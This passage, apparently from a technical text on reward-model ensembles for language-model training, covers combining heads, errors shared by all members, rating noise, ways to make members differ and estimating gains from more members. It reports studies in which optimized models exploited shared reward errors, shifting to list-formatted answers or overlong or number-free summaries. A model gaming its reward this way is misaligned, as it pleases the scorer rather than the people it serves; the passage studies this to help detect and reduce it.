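The method of combining the heads mattered at least as much as their number. Qiao and colleagues trained a small network to give more weight to the heads likely to be reliable at each step, and then shifted weight towards the lower scores. Leaving out either adjustment lowered performance by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Because of this weighting, the results don't show how a plain average would change with the number of heads. The training labels came from automatically checked solutions, not human votes.

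Sharing parameters can make even an ensemble of complete language models practical. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) trains one in which each member implicitly encodes a reward function. A randomly chosen member writes each response, so disagreement among members leads the system to try more varied responses instead of avoiding uncertain ones. Running 16 members takes 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than running one.

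### Errors that every member shares

Every row of the variance table levels off at the value of the correlation, because averaging leaves the shared part of the error unchanged. Taking the lowest score has the same limitation. Suppose each member has a 20% chance of overrating a certain kind of bad response, and half of that chance comes from a mistake all members make together. The chance that every member overrates the response is 11% with two members and 10.1% with three, and it never falls below 10%.

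Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes in ensembles of five. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. When they rewarded summaries for quality, the summaries doubled in length. When they rewarded summaries for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors less likely but the summaries less useful. Training on any single member of the factual accuracy ensemble had the same effect.

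The members agreed about these responses because the responses were unlike anything in the training data and all the members extrapolated from it in the same way. Low disagreement is therefore weakest as evidence of low uncertainty when optimization has moved the model furthest.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can reveal a shared error. If every member gives lists one undeserved point, the scores, and therefore the disagreement among them, are the same as if lists really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as new human ratings or, in mathematics, a check of the final answer.

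Noise in outside ratings makes the members' errors look more correlated than they are, because an error in a rating shifts every member's measured error in the same direction. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and the true correlation is 0.5, ratings with a noise variance of 0.5 raise the measured variance to 1.5 and the covariance from 0.5 to 1, so the measured correlation is 0.67. Afrin and Shihab remove this bias by measuring the members' errors against two sources of ratings and computing the covariance between the two sets of errors. Rating noise that is independent between the sources then cancels on average.

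The correction fails if the two sources make related mistakes, and good sources are hard to find for open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab found that two learned judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Making the members differ

The useful number of members depends on what the developer varies between them. In the simplest design, each member is a linear head on fixed features, trained on the same votes with a penalty on large weights. This problem has a single best solution, so if training runs to completion, every random start leads to the same reward function, and a hundred heads provide no more information than one.

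Designs that share most of the model therefore need another source of variety. Qiao and colleagues add a different fixed random function to each head's output, so each head has to learn a different correction. Menet and colleagues give each response a random whole-number weight for each member, averaging one, so some members ignore a response that others count twice. This imitates drawing a new sample of data for each member. It shows how much the scores depend on particular examples, but it can't correct a bias found throughout the dataset.

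Ensemble members can also differ in their pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text each was trained on. They made five reward functions from each model. On ordinary validation data, all 25 had almost the same accuracy. But when two reward functions from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

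In one comparison on summarization, a single reward function selected summaries that beat the untuned model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Five members from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from different runs raised it to 90%, more than doubling the gain without adding members. Few developers can afford to pretrain several models, but starting from existing models by different organizations may offer some of the same variety.

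### Estimating the gain from more members

A developer who has trained five members can estimate what a larger ensemble would add. The test should use responses from the language model after optimization, since members that agree on the original data may disagree on these. The developer compares each score with outside ratings on the same scale, subtracts each prompt's average error, and computes the variance for single members and for the average of all five. If the average has a variance of 0.68 times a single member's, the formula gives

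$$\rho = \frac{5 \times 0.68 - 1}{4} = 0.6.$$

Even an unlimited number of similar members would lower the variance only from 0.68 to 0.60. The typical error would fall by about 6%, which is unlikely to justify training more copies.

To compare smaller sizes directly, the developer should average the results over every subset of each size. Otherwise, one unusually good member could make a size look better than it is. Afrin and Shihab did this with all 31 subsets of five judges on school mathematics problems. With all five judges, the share of prompts where the system chose a correct answer was 2.8 percentage points higher than with the average single judge. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average at choosing correct answers, but the generator was a small model that solved only 3% of the problems.

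Some developers will want to both represent groups and measure uncertainty. For the example population, they could train three copies of each member, making nine reward functions, and average the copies' scores within A, B and C before applying the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. C's copies will probably disagree most with one another because the group cast the fewest votes, and training more copies can't make up for that shortage. Taking the lowest of all nine scores would be a mistake because it would treat C's dislike of a response as evidence that A's reward function had scored it too high.
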